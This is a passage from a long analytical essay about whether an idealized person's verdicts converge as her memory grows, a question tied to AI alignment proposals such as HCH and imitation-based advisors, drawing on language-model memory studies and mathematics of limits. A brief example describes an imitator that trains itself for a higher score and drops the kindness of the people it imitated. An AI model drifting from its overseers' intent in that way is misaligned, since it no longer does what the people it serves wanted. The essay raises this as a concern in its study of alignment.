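A falling score can thus mean that the reasoner has started answering a different question. The same could happen under the memory proposal. Someone with an enormous dossier on a man might drift from asking "Was he at the scene?" to asking "Is he the sort of man who would be?", and her verdicts might still converge, but on an answer to the second question.

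Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, later looked inside 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The prompts always showed the correct answers to earlier letters, so the models couldn't build on their own mistakes, and there was little sign of drift. The models still got worse as n grew. In the 2-back task, the typical model wrongly accepted 79% of lures, which are letters that match a neighbour of the right position, but only 4% of other letters that didn't match.

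One explanation is that the models look in the wrong place. Another is that they find the right letter but let other letters interfere with the decision. Several of Gong's results favour interference:

- When a model missed a true match in the 2-back task, its most important components had looked elsewhere only 16% of the time.
- A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could tell matches from lures almost perfectly. The model's own answers did so only a little better than chance.
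- Making the components focus more sharply barely helped. Removing half of the information about which letters stood in the other positions helped in 42 of 43 cases. With this change, the largest model did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back.

The last change can't serve as a remedy, because the experimenter has to know the right position in advance. But it separates holding information from using it more clearly than a recall test could. The model had the information it needed to reject the lure and accepted it anyway. Similarly, a reader of the burglary dossier might remember that the neighbour was wearing someone else's glasses and still be swayed by her account. If so, extra memory might not change the reader's verdict, because the reader already has the fact that ought to change it.

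### More memory, more reasoning

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, compared memory with the abilities to ignore distractions and to adapt to change. They measured the first with the flanker task, in which a person has to respond to the middle letter of a row while the letters around it call for a different response. They measured the second with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each choice was right, so she has to work out the rule herself. The rule changes without warning after 10 to 15 cards.

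| Task | Six language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | about 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | about 0% |
| Middle letter, with conflicting neighbours | 40–60% | 93–96% |
| Card sorting, across three sets of instructions | 12–52% | 77% |

The models remembered far more than people do but made poorer use of it. These were open models from 2024, and newer systems may well do better, but the scores still show that a much larger memory can come without better control over it. The models had little trouble recalling digits in order but made many errors when they only had to reverse them. Longer contexts can also make models less accurate. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models failed to retrieve information within their context window, and in Hu and Lewis's study, Llama's accuracy fell steadily as the right letter got further away.

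De Langis and colleagues also tested whether letting a model reason at length would make up for this. It did in the flanker task, where Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 47% to 91% when the letters conflicted, although the reasoning ran to several hundred tokens or more for a decision that people make in half a second. In card sorting, with instructions like those that people receive, the reasoning version of the same model got 14% right and the ordinary version 31%. The difference may be partly noise, as the margins of error are wide. But the reasoning often repeated itself, included invented cards or failed to finish within 30,000 tokens. In one case, a model's output stated that its last choice had been correct and then raised the possibility that the rule had changed, although the instructions were to keep any rule that worked.

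Of these tasks, card sorting is the most like revising a verdict, because each new piece of feedback should either confirm the current rule or overturn it. A reasoner with plenty of capacity and time can apparently reason her way into abandoning a correct answer. This makes it less likely that extra capacity alone would bring a person's verdicts closer to what she ought to think.

### Seven stages don't determine the limit

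A developer might hope to learn the pattern from small capacities and let an AI system continue it. Consider two sequences of verdicts:

A_n = yes for every n.

B_n = yes for n ≤ 7, and no for n > 7.

A and B give a learner the same seven verdicts, so it has to make the same prediction for both. Since A settles on yes and B on no, the prediction is wrong for one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help. If the learner predicts yes with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, and these can't both be more than 1/2. The argument also works for a trillion stages instead of seven. It works for a million questions too, because every question has a second sequence that matches the verdicts so far but settles on the opposite answer.

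B is as contrived as quus, but the dossier provides a more natural pair. The two people described earlier both answer yes if the support exceeds 0.7, but one adds up everything and the other ignores trifles. They agree through stage 7, and the support is 0.617 at stage 6 and 0.760 at stage 7. One learner might predict that the support will stay at its latest value. Another might notice that it has been going up and down, and predict the average of the last two values.

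| | Adds up everything | Ignores trifles |
|---|---|---|
| True limit | 0.693, no | 0.760, yes |
| First learner predicts | 0.760, yes | 0.760, yes |
| Second learner predicts | 0.688, no | 0.688, no |

Each learner gets one person right and the other wrong. The seven stages give no basis for trusting one learner over the other, because the two differ only in their assumptions about unseen stages. Machine learning researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias.

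With the right bias, a few stages may be enough to determine the limit. If we knew that a person's credence at stage n had the form a + b/n, then credences of 0.9 at stage 1 and 0.7 at stage 2 would give a limit of 0.5. If the form were a + b/n², the same credences would give a limit of 0.633. The He and Wu machine could generalize from short strings to very long ones because its designers gave it a memory that worked the same way at every length. Nobody knows of a comparable fact about judgment, and a preference for the simplest continuation would need its own defence.

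Real learners can also fail to generalize across much smaller gaps. GPT-5.4 became better at imitating how people repeat digits after Wang and colleagues showed it five people's results on that task. When they instead showed it the kinds of mistakes the same people made in recognizing words, its imitation of digit recall hardly improved, even though both tasks test working memory.

Stage 8 may even include things that no record of the earlier stages contains. *Draft/WIP*, a post on an online forum, conjectures that people can create a new concept only if they can hold all its parts in mind at once. If that is right, a person with eight places might form a concept with eight parts and judge the whole dossier by it. A model trained on her earlier answers would have no examples of her using that concept.

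### Can an imitator keep learning?

In the discussion of the 2025 advisor proposal, the critic who doubted that a model could imitate months of human learning suggested a test with chess. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose its training stops at a rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and developers then train an ordinary neural network on records of AlphaZero's whole development up to that point. The test is whether the network could continue the improvement to 3,500, far beyond any human, with no further training and no games against itself.

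The critic was confident that it couldn't. AlphaZero improves over millions of games. In each one it searches through possible moves, running a large network thousands of times, and after the game it adjusts that network. A network that had only seen the records would have to do all of this internally. The critic thought the only realistic way to get something that learns like AlphaZero is to build AlphaZero, and that getting something that learns like a person would require reverse-engineering the brain.

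The proposal's author replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. Current models can imitate this learning only over short periods, but better methods might extend those periods. The author thought that a future imitator could reach a chess rating of 3,500 if it had the same simulator as AlphaZero and played about as many games, though it might not need AlphaZero's search.

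Another participant argued, using Go as an example, that a language model could do the search in writing. The model would write down a position and estimate how good each move is, imagine the 14 best moves and the replies to them, and then correct its estimates. About 200 positions would fit in a window of 200,000 tokens. Training the model on its corrected estimates would improve its play, and it could then repeat the process.

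The critic accepted that this might work, but the method adjusts the model as it goes, which the test had ruled out. A system that improves in this way is no longer a pure imitator, so the argument that imitation is safe may no longer apply to it. For example, a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, and then trains itself to get a higher score, will soon stop being kind to them. The author answered that the additional learning should itself imitate how people learn, with no separate goal such as a score. Neither the critic nor the author ran the test.

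The claim about chess may be right, but a record that ends at 2,500 is equally consistent with a player who never improves again. The imitator can get past 2,500 because chess has rules and a winner, so it can test which new moves work. The memory proposal offers no such feedback. A model that predicts a person's verdict at stage 8 can't check the prediction against her actual verdict, since she has never been at stage 8. The model might become a better judge by some other standard, but it couldn't check whether it was still predicting her verdicts.

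## What if the verdicts never settle?

If a person keeps changing her mind about a question however large her memory becomes, the question has no limit verdict for an AI system to imitate. Developers could leave such questions unanswered or replace the limit with something that always exists. Which option makes sense depends partly on why her verdicts keep changing.

### A question about the copy's answer

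In HCH, the person at depth n can consult a copy of herself at depth n − 1. Suppose we ask her, "Will the copy you consult answer no to this question?" At depth 0 she has no copy to consult, so let's say she answers no. At depth 1 the copy answers no, so the right answer is yes. At depth 2 the copy answers yes, so the right answer is no. The answers alternate forever, and every answer from depth 1 on is correct.

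If the depth has no limit, the person and the copy are in the same position and must give the same answer, so neither yes nor no would be right. This version of HCH therefore has no solution for this question, though it can have several for other circular questions.

Nobody needs an AI system to answer that question, but a forecast can have the same structure. Suppose the copy forecasts whether traffic will jam a bridge tomorrow, and drivers hear the forecast. If it predicts a jam, they take another road and the bridge stays clear. If it predicts a clear bridge, they all use the bridge and cause a jam. At every depth, a person asked what will happen once drivers have heard the copy's forecast must contradict it.

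### When each consideration outweighs the last

The verdict on the original dossier settles because the dossier's weights shrink. If the weights instead grow, as in 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, the support is 1 at stage 1, −1 at stage 2, 2 at stage 3 and −2 at stage 4. A person who answers yes when the support exceeds 0.5 will answer yes whenever she has room for an odd number of considerations and no whenever she has room for an even number. The verdicts don't become more tentative as her memory grows, because the support moves further from 0.5. The support is −500 at stage 1,000 and 501 at stage 1,001.

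In the conference talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) gives a reason to expect such reversals in practice. He defines a crucial consideration as one that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct our efforts, not just adjust it. His example is a hiker who is fine-tuning her course and the amount of water she carries when she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so her calculations are worthless.

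A deliberation ladder is a series of crucial considerations about the same goal that point in opposite directions. Bostrom illustrates it with someone who is deciding whether to vote:

| Step | Consideration | Vote? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A vote helps to elect the better candidate. | yes |
| 2 | One vote almost certainly won't change the result. | no |
| 3 | The result affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of changing it is worth a trip. | yes |
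| 4 | If the election is close, about half the voters are choosing the wrong candidate. Either the candidates are equally good or voters are poor judges. | no |
| 5 | She is a better judge than most voters. | yes |
| 6 | Almost everyone thinks so, and they are often wrong. | no |
| 7 | Few people reason this carefully, so she really is special. | yes |
| 8 | Someone so special has better things to do with her time. | no |
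| 9 | Her friends will think her disloyal if she stays at home, and she will lose influence. | yes |
| 10 | Her sophisticated reasons for staying at home may impress them. | no |

Bostrom saw no reason to think that the ladder ended there: "it's just that we ran out of steam at this point."

He builds another about whether to fund nanotechnology. It could bring better medicine and clean energy, but also new weapons of mass destruction. If responsible people refuse to develop it, irresponsible people will. But the responsible people are already ahead, so extra money would leave less time to prepare for the dangers. Then again, nobody will prepare seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts early will take longer, which leaves more time. Yet it would be safer to develop superintelligent machines first, because they could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology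 couldn't remove the danger from them. Finally, opposing the funding would annoy the scientists whose cooperation matters.

Bostrom offered his two ladders, of seven and ten steps, only as illustrations, and they can't show that anyone's verdicts would keep reversing forever. He expects few ladders when people pursue ordinary goals such as a healthy family and a good career, because billions of people have tried this and learned from the results. He expects many when someone tries to do the most good for everyone over billions of years, since most of what matters is unfamiliar and the goal is hard to make precise. Developers might particularly want an idealized person's judgment on questions of the second kind, because nobody can check the answers by trial and error.

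Bostrom suggests that a person on a ladder change her estimates by less than each new argument seems to warrant, because new crucial considerations keep turning up. After nine reversals, she should allow for a tenth. Her credence might then settle near 1/2, even if each new argument still switched her verdict between yes and no.

### A fixed rule leads to a cycle

In one idealized version of HCH, the answers must eventually repeat. This version assumes that every message, whether a question or an answer, is shorter than 10 kilobytes. There are only finitely many such messages, so an enormous table could list an answer to each one. The person sits in a room with one question, looks up anything she likes in the table, and writes down her answer. Repeating this for every possible question produces a new table. If the old table contains the answers of HCH at some depth, the new one contains the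 answers at the next depth.

There are only finitely many possible tables, so the sequence must eventually return to one it has already reached. If the person always responds the same way to the same situation, each table always leads to the same next table, so from then on the sequence repeats in a cycle, which has length one if the sequence has reached a fixed point.

Take just two questions. The first is the one about the copy's answer, and the second is "Will the copy give different answers to these two questions?" If she answers no to both at depth 0, the sequence goes through all four possible tables before it repeats:

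| Depth | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no |
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

We can add more questions, each with an instruction to reverse the copy's answer if the copy answers yes to all the earlier questions, and otherwise to repeat it. Every extra question doubles the length of the cycle. Ten questions give a cycle of 1,024 depths, and a hundred give one of about 10^30. The guarantee of a cycle may therefore have no practical value.

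In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed that language models can fall into much shorter cycles. They had GPT-4o and other models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Although many wordings were possible, the models tended to alternate between two. GPT-4o-mini, for example, described the Senate filibuster as a safeguard that prevents 51 senators from dominating the minority, then as a protection that stops them from overpowering it, then as a safeguard again. On a scale where 1 means each version exactly repeats the one two rounds earlier, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. The pattern persisted when the researchers varied the prompt or alternated between models.

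The argument about tables doesn't explain why these cycles are so short. Wang and colleagues suggest that they are short because paraphrasing is reversible, since the original sentence is also a paraphrase of its own paraphrase. They found the same pattern in other reversible tasks, including translation into another language and back. A person who restates her earlier conclusions at every stage might fall into a similar cycle, even if she had no reason to change her mind.

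### Growing memory doesn't have to repeat

The argument about tables requires a finite number of ways of answering and a fixed rule that leads from each to the next. A person with growing memory may have neither. If she can store n yes-or-no facts at stage n, her memory has 2^n possible states, a number that grows at every stage, so no state ever has to recur. She may also read something new at each stage, and then her previous answers don't determine her next ones.

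Suppose most considerations in a dossier are trivial, but numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on each overturn the verdict reached before them. The person answers yes at stage 1, no at stages 2 and 3, yes from 4 to 7, and no from 8 to 15, with each run twice as long as the one before. Her verdict never settles, but it never enters a cycle either, because the runs in a cycle can't keep getting longer. If the important considerations came at irregular intervals, there might be no pattern at all.

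### The lamp after two minutes

The verdict a person with infinite memory would reach from the whole dossier is a separate matter from the limit of her verdicts at the finite stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) describes a puzzle that illustrates why, which J. F. Thomson introduced in 1954. Somebody switches a lamp off, then on a minute later, off half a minute after that, on after another quarter of a minute, and so on. By the end of two minutes she has used the switch infinitely many times. It seems that the lamp can't be on, because each time she switched it on she later switched it off, and that it can't be off either, because each time she switched it off she later switched it on. Thomson took this as a sign that the task is impossible.

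Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that Thomson had described the lamp only at moments before the two minutes were up, so it could be on or off at the end without contradicting the description. In 1996 John Earman and John Norton designed a lamp of each kind. A metal ball bounces on a metal plate, and each bounce takes half as long as the one before, so the ball comes to rest on the plate after a finite time. The lamp flickers infinitely often before then, and it ends up on if contact between the ball and the plate completes its circuit, or off if contact breaks the circuit.

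The burglary dossier, in which each consideration undermines the one before it, leaves the same freedom. A trusting reader answers yes unless some objection has no reply, while a sceptical reader answers no unless some supporting point has no reply. At any finite stage, only the latest consideration lacks a reply, so both readers answer yes at odd stages and no at even ones.

If both readers had the entire endless dossier, they would find a reply to every consideration in it. The trusting reader would find no unanswered objection and say yes, while the sceptical reader would find no unanswered support and say no. So even if we knew a person's verdict at every finite stage, we wouldn't know what she would say with infinite memory, and somebody would have to add that to the definition.

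### The cylinder and the stretched ball

Even when the verdicts settle, the limit verdict can differ from the infinite reasoner's. For example, if we ask the person whether the part of the dossier she has in mind includes a last consideration, she correctly answers yes at every finite stage, so the limit verdict is yes. But if she had the whole endless dossier in mind, she would correctly answer no.

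In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) draws a distinction that fits this case. An approximation is an inexact description of the system we are studying. An idealization is another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties provide such a description. For example, when a stone falls through thin air, its speed after a short time t is approximately gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula gt is an approximation. A stone falling through a vacuum is an idealization, because it is a different stone whose speed is exactly gt.

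We can't always find an idealization to go with an approximation. Norton takes a ball of radius 1 and stretches it in one direction, so that the distance a from its centre to either tip grows while its width stays the same. Its volume is 4πa/3, and when a is large its surface area is close to π²a. The ratio of area to volume therefore approaches

π²a ÷ (4πa/3) = 3π/4, or about 2.356.

The shape approaches an endless cylinder of radius 1. Every length L of that cylinder has a curved surface of 2πL and a volume of πL, so its ratio of surface to volume is 2. The stretched ball's ratio doesn't approach 2, because the ball tapers along its whole length, however long it gets. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long stretched ball would give an answer about 15% too low.

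Another of Norton's examples has no limit system. As a ball grows equally in all directions, its ratio of surface area to volume, which is 3/r for a ball of radius r, approaches 0. But there is no infinite ball to have a ratio of 0, because its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and every point in space is a finite distance from the centre.

In Norton's terms, a limit verdict is an approximation. It describes the verdicts of the later stages without requiring a person with infinite memory, an idea that might make no more sense than the infinite ball. But when the verdicts never settle, we therefore can't rely on such a person to decide. Even if we could define her, her answer might differ from those of the later stages, just as the cylinder's ratio differs from the stretched ball's.

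### Answering only where the verdict is stable

Developers could accept that some questions have no verdict. The philosophers Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap take a similar approach to truth in their revision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) explains. They start with a guess about which sentences are true, use it to work out which sentences ought to be true, and repeat. Consider these four sentences:

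- A: "B is true or C is true."
- B: "A is true."
- C: "A is not true."
- D: "D is not true."

If the initial guess is that none of them is true, the revisions go as follows:

| Revision | Is A true? | Is B true? | Is C true? | Is D true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |

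The first three sentences soon settle, each on the same value whatever the initial guess. D, the liar sentence, changes at every revision, and Gupta and Belnap don't force a value on it. They call a sentence categorically true only if it becomes true and stays true in every sequence of revisions that their rules allow.

For the memory proposal, the equivalent would be to answer yes or no where the verdict settles and give no answer elsewhere. This avoids inventing an opinion for anyone. But the system would have no target on some of the questions that developers most want to ask, and, as we saw, no general method can identify those questions in advance. The system may still have to act. Bostrom advises people who suspect they have missed a crucial consideration to avoid hasty and irrevocable steps and do more analysis, which would be a reasonable default here.

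The stable answers also don't always fit together. Suppose the person's verdict on a claim alternates forever. She can still answer yes at every stage when we ask whether the claim is either true or false, so that answer is stable even though her answers to whether it is true and whether it is false are not. The mismatch is worse in the earlier example of 9 + 1, 99 + 1, 999 + 1 and so on, where the limit verdict on every sum is yes. If we ask at any stage whether she now answers yes to all of them, the correct answer is no, so the limit verdict on that question is no.

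Gupta and Belnap deal with a similar mismatch by continuing the revisions past all the finite stages. At the first infinite stage, a sentence that has settled keeps its value, and one that hasn't may take either value, which is the same freedom Benacerraf found in the lamp. The revisions then continue as before, and they assert only what holds whichever values are chosen. In the memory proposal, though, an infinite stage would be a person with infinite memory, and the limit was supposed to make such a person unnecessary.

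### Averaging over stages

An average gives a value to some verdicts that never settle. Count yes as 1 and no as 0, and after each stage N calculate

(J_1(q) + J_2(q) + … + J_N(q)) / N.

For the sequence yes, no, yes, no and so on, this approaches 1/2. But averages can fail to settle too. In the dossier where numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on overturn everything, the runs of yes and no double in length, and each new run is long enough to pull the average back:

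| After stage | Latest run | Yes verdicts so far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1.000 |
| 3 | no | 1 | 0.333 |
| 7 | yes | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | no | 5 | 0.333 |
| 31 | yes | 21 | 0.677 |
| 63 | no | 21 | 0.333 |

The average swings forever between 1/3 and a peak that approaches 2/3. If we gave stage n a weight of 1/n, all the long runs would count about equally, and the weighted average would approach 1/2. But if a verdict changed at stages 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, the weighted average would also swing forever between about 1/3 and 2/3.

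Even when the average settles, it depends on which stages we include. If the verdict alternates, starting with yes, then leaving out stages 4, 8, 12 and so on raises the average share of yes verdicts from half to two-thirds. An ordinary limit, when it exists, stays the same whichever stages we leave out, as long as infinitely many remain.

The result also depends on whether we average the verdicts or the support. With weights of 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, the average verdict is 1/2. If we average the support instead, the running averages are 1, 0, 2/3, 0, 3/5, 0 and so on, alternating between 0 and numbers that approach 1/2. Averaging those averages gives 1/4, which is below the person's threshold of 0.5, so the answer would be no.

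Thomson considered assigning his lamp the average value, 1/2, but objected that this doesn't correspond to any state of the lamp. The same objection applies to people. At each step, someone on the voting ladder thinks either that she clearly should vote or that she clearly shouldn't, so she is never undecided. Similarly, a general who keeps switching between an attack at dawn and an attack at dusk doesn't favour attacking at noon, the average of the two times.

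The average can still be read as the share of stages with a yes verdict, much as a referendum result is the share of voters who said yes, even though no voter has to hold the opinion "52%". If each stage's verdicts are consistent and the averages settle, the averages also obey the laws of probability. A developer who had no idea which of the later stages to trust could reasonably use the share as her own credence, but it would measure her uncertainty about the person rather than the person's judgment.

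Mixing the stages during construction has a similar effect. Suppose each copy in HCH consults one of the two previous depths at random instead of always the last one. On the question about the copy's answer, the chance of a yes goes from 0 to 1, then 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.5625 and 0.406, and it approaches 1/2. The probability settles, but anyone who asks still gets a yes or a no at random.

### A value for every sequence

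Mathematicians have stronger tools that never fail to give a value. A Banach limit, which takes its name from the Polish mathematician Stefan Banach, assigns a number to every bounded sequence and obeys these rules:

- If the sequence has an ordinary limit, the Banach limit is the same.
- The Banach limit of the sum of two sequences is the sum of their Banach limits, and multiplying a sequence by a constant multiplies its Banach limit by the same constant.
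- A sequence with no negative terms doesn't get a negative value.
- Dropping the first term doesn't change the value.

These rules are enough to give the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … a value of 1/2. If we drop the first term, we get 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which must have the same value. The two sequences add up to 1, 1, 1, 1, …, whose value is 1, so each must have a value of 1/2.

When the runs double in length, the rules no longer determine the value. Different Banach limits can give 0, 1, or any number in between. The person's verdicts include ever longer runs of only yes and ever longer runs of only no, and a Banach limit can take its value from either kind.

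A free ultrafilter always gives a yes or a no. It sorts every set of stages into large or small. Finite sets are small. Either a set or its complement is large, but never both. Any set that contains a large set is large, and the stages shared by two large sets also form a large set. The verdict on a question is yes if the stages at which the answer is yes form a large set, and no otherwise.

Unlike an average, this method produces an answer that a person could give. It also preserves logic. If the stages that accept one claim form a large set, and the stages that accept another do too, then the stages that accept both also form a large set. The combined verdicts are consistent as long as each stage is.

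Different free ultrafilters can give different answers. If the verdict is yes at odd stages and no at even ones, the answer is yes under the free ultrafilters for which the odd stages count as large, and no under the others. The person's judgment gives us no reason to prefer either answer. The proofs that free ultrafilters and Banach limits exist use the axiom of choice and don't show how to construct a particular one, so a developer couldn't choose one and program it. If she accepted only the yes-or-no answers that are the same under every free ultrafilter, she would be back with the ordinary limit, because those are exactly the verdicts that settle.

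### Stopping at a finite stage

The simplest repair is to choose a stage N in advance and use its verdict. Every question then has an answer, and any question that has settled by stage N gets its limit verdict. For a question that never settles, the choice of N can determine the answer. With weights of 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, the verdict is no at stage 1,000,000 and yes at stage 1,000,001.

Chess programs face a similar problem because they can't follow every line of play to the end of the game. Bostrom describes how they look a certain number of moves ahead and then judge the position with a rough formula based on the pieces left, the safety of the king and so on. He suggests that someone trying to do the most good could also use a simple rule, such as maximizing the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, although he warns that the rule won't always give the right answer.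 Such a rule may be sensible, but someone has to choose it, and the person at stage N might not agree with it.

Chess programs also avoid stopping in the middle of an exchange of captures, since a player who has just taken a pawn with her queen may be about to lose the queen. A person reading the burglary dossier could refuse to stop until the latest objection had a reply, but then she would always stop on a yes, just as she would always stop on a no if she waited for an objection to the latest supporting point.

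A more cautious rule is to answer only if every stage from N to 2N gives the same verdict. This rule correctly gives no answer when the runs double in length, because every such range contains a change of verdict. It would often wrongly give an answer if each run were a hundred times as long as the last. It can also fail to answer when the verdict does eventually settle, as it would on the original dossier with the threshold of 0.693147 and N at 1 million. Developers would still have to choose N. They might well pick the largest memory they could afford to model, but that would depend on their budget, not on anything about the person.

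## Can different routes end in different limits?

A person's verdict can settle on different answers depending on the route she takes as her memory grows. Reading her material in another order, misreading something early on, or gaining time faster than memory can each change her limit verdict. This path dependence is harder to notice than endless wavering, because anyone who follows a single route sees an ordinary settled verdict.

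### The same considerations in another order

Take the original dossier, with its weights of 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and a person who answers yes when the support exceeds 0.5. Now rearrange it so that two objections follow each point in favour:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

The new dossier contains every consideration exactly once. The hundredth now comes 75th and the 101st comes 151st, so she still reaches each of them at some finite stage. But her limit verdict changes:

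| Stage | Support, original order | Verdict | Support, new order | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | yes | 1.000 | yes |
| 2 | 0.500 | no | 0.500 | no |
| 3 | 0.833 | yes | 0.250 | no |
| 4 | 0.583 | yes | 0.583 | yes |
| 5 | 0.783 | yes | 0.417 | no |
| 6 | 0.617 | yes | 0.292 | no |
| 7 | 0.760 | yes | 0.492 | no |
| Limit | 0.693 | yes | 0.347 | no |

To see why the support halves, subtract from each point in favour the objection that comes right after it. This turns 1 − 1/2 into 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 into 1/6, and so on, which leaves

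1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

This is the original series with every weight halved. More generally, if she alternates between p points in favour and q objections, the support approaches ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q). With three objections for every two points in favour, the limit is 0.490, which is low enough for her to answer no.

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proved that, for any total, the points in favour and the objections can be ordered so that the support approaches it. Suppose someone wants the support to approach 2. He presents the first eight points in favour, which add up to 2.02, then the strongest objection, which brings the support down to 1.52. Thirteen more points in favour bring it back above 2. He can always continue this way, because the points in favour have an infinite total and so do the objections. He overshoots by no more than the last weight he used, and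 the weights shrink towards zero, so the support approaches 2.

Small changes of order don't affect the limit. If no consideration moves by more than 100 places, each of the two versions at stage n contains at most 100 considerations that the other lacks, and these all carry very little weight when n is large. The limit can change only if there is no bound on how far considerations move from their original places.

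The order of reading doesn't affect the limit if the series converges absolutely, which means that it still has a finite total when every minus sign becomes a plus. With weights of 1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8 and so on, the considerations have a total importance of 2, and the support approaches 2/3 in any order. After the first ten, everything the reader hasn't read adds up to at most 1/512, even if it all points the same way. In the original dossier, the unread objections still have an infinite total weight after a billion considerations, and the support stays steady only because points in favour are mixed in with them.

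The condition may well hold for a burglary case, where a few facts could outweigh everything else. It's less clear that it holds for the effects of a policy over centuries, where each effect has further effects. The condition applies only to considerations with fixed weights. If reading one consideration changes how she reads another, the order can matter even in a dossier of two pages.

### Early accidents

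People often read ambiguous material in the light of what they already think. A neighbour who seems nervous looks guilty to someone who suspects him and shy to someone who trusts him. Pólya's urn is a simple model of where this can lead.

The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this for ever. Pemantle explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007) that the share of red balls settles with probability 1, but the value it settles on is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The share settles because its expected change is always zero, so Doob's theorem applies. The spread is already even after two draws, when the chances of having drawn two red balls, one or none are each 1/3. Economists call the same behaviour lock-in.

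The model is easy to adapt to readers, though Pemantle doesn't discuss them. A red ball stands for a consideration that the person took to favour the claim, and a black ball for one that she took to count against it. She begins with one faint impression on each side. Every page is ambiguous, and the chance that she reads the next one as favourable is the share of her impressions so far that are favourable. Favourable readings end up in the majority with probability 3/4 if she reads the first page as favourable, and with probability 2,047/2,048 if she reads the first ten that way. Two copies of her who start afresh with the same dossier will reach opposite majorities half the time.

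A small change to the urn stops the limit from depending on chance. In a version by Bernard Friedman, each draw adds balls of both colours. Even if it adds 1,000 of the colour drawn and only one of the other, the share of red always approaches 1/2, which Pemantle notes many people find counterintuitive. This wouldn't help the reader much, because the 1/2 comes from the symmetry of the rule and not from the contents of the dossier. The approach to 1/2 is also extremely slow. With these numbers, an early lead in share halves, on average, only after the number of draws has grown by a factor of more than 10^150.

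Some clear evidence would help her more. Suppose one page in ten is so clear that she reads it the same way whatever she already thinks, and 70% of the clear pages favour the claim. If the share of favourable readings so far is x, the chance that the next one is favourable is

0.9x + 0.1 × 0.7.

This equals x only when x is 0.7. The share tends to fall when it is above 0.7 and rise when it is below, so it settles on 0.7 regardless of how she read the first pages. But memory must grow about a thousandfold for an early lead to shrink by half, and roughly a quarter of the lead remains after a million pages. Path dependence may therefore disappear in the limit but remain at every stage that developers could model.

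### Memory and time

A builder who enlarges a person's memory also has to decide how much time to give her. Suppose she has room for m pages and t hours to think. Each page contains one point in favour of a claim, and each hour of thought brings one objection to mind. Her credence is the share of points in favour:

m / (m + t).

With a fixed number of hours and ever more memory, her credence approaches 1. With a fixed memory and ever more hours, it approaches 0. If both grow, the result depends on how fast one grows compared with the other:

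| Hours | Credence at m = 100 | Credence at m = 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of m | 0.909 | 0.990 | 1 |
| m | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| m² | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0 |

A builder could defend more than one of these routes. Allowing an hour for every page seems fair, but a person who wants to compare every pair of pages needs time that grows roughly as m², and with that much time the objections win.

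To rule out path dependence, we need a single value that her credence stays close to whenever memory m and time t are both large, whatever their ratio. Checking what happens when one grows and the other stays fixed isn't enough. If her credence were mt/(m² + t²), for example, it would approach 0 in both of those cases but would be 1/2 whenever m and t were equal.

HCH has the same problem. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth points out that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and of how much time she has to think. A deeper tree doesn't help anyone learn calculus in a day, but if the thinking time increases first, the person at the top can learn it herself.

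### Theories that trust themselves

A person with a larger memory will presumably rely on some of the conclusions she reached with a smaller one. Logicians have studied an exact version of this kind of self-trust. In their sense, a theory consists of some axioms and everything that follows from them. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a theory is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer can list, it can't prove its own consistency. But anyone who accepts the theory presumably believes that it is consistent and can add that belief as a new axiom. Let T_0 be Peano arithmetic. Then

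T_1 = T_0 + "T_0 is consistent"

T_2 = T_1 + "T_1 is consistent"

and so on. Each theory proves something that the one before it couldn't. Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), asked whether this process could eventually solve every problem. He combined all the finite stages into one theory, which logicians now write as T_ω, where ω (omega) stands for the first stage after all the finite ones. Then he continued with T_(ω+1), which adds "T_ω is consistent". A footnote warns that the situation is "not quite so simple" as this suggests.

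Statements of arithmetic are about numbers, so "T_ω is consistent" can refer to T_ω only through a rule for listing its axioms. Many different rules produce the same list. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, explains that the choice of rule at such a stage depends on how one approaches that stage. This choice affects what T_(ω+1) can prove.

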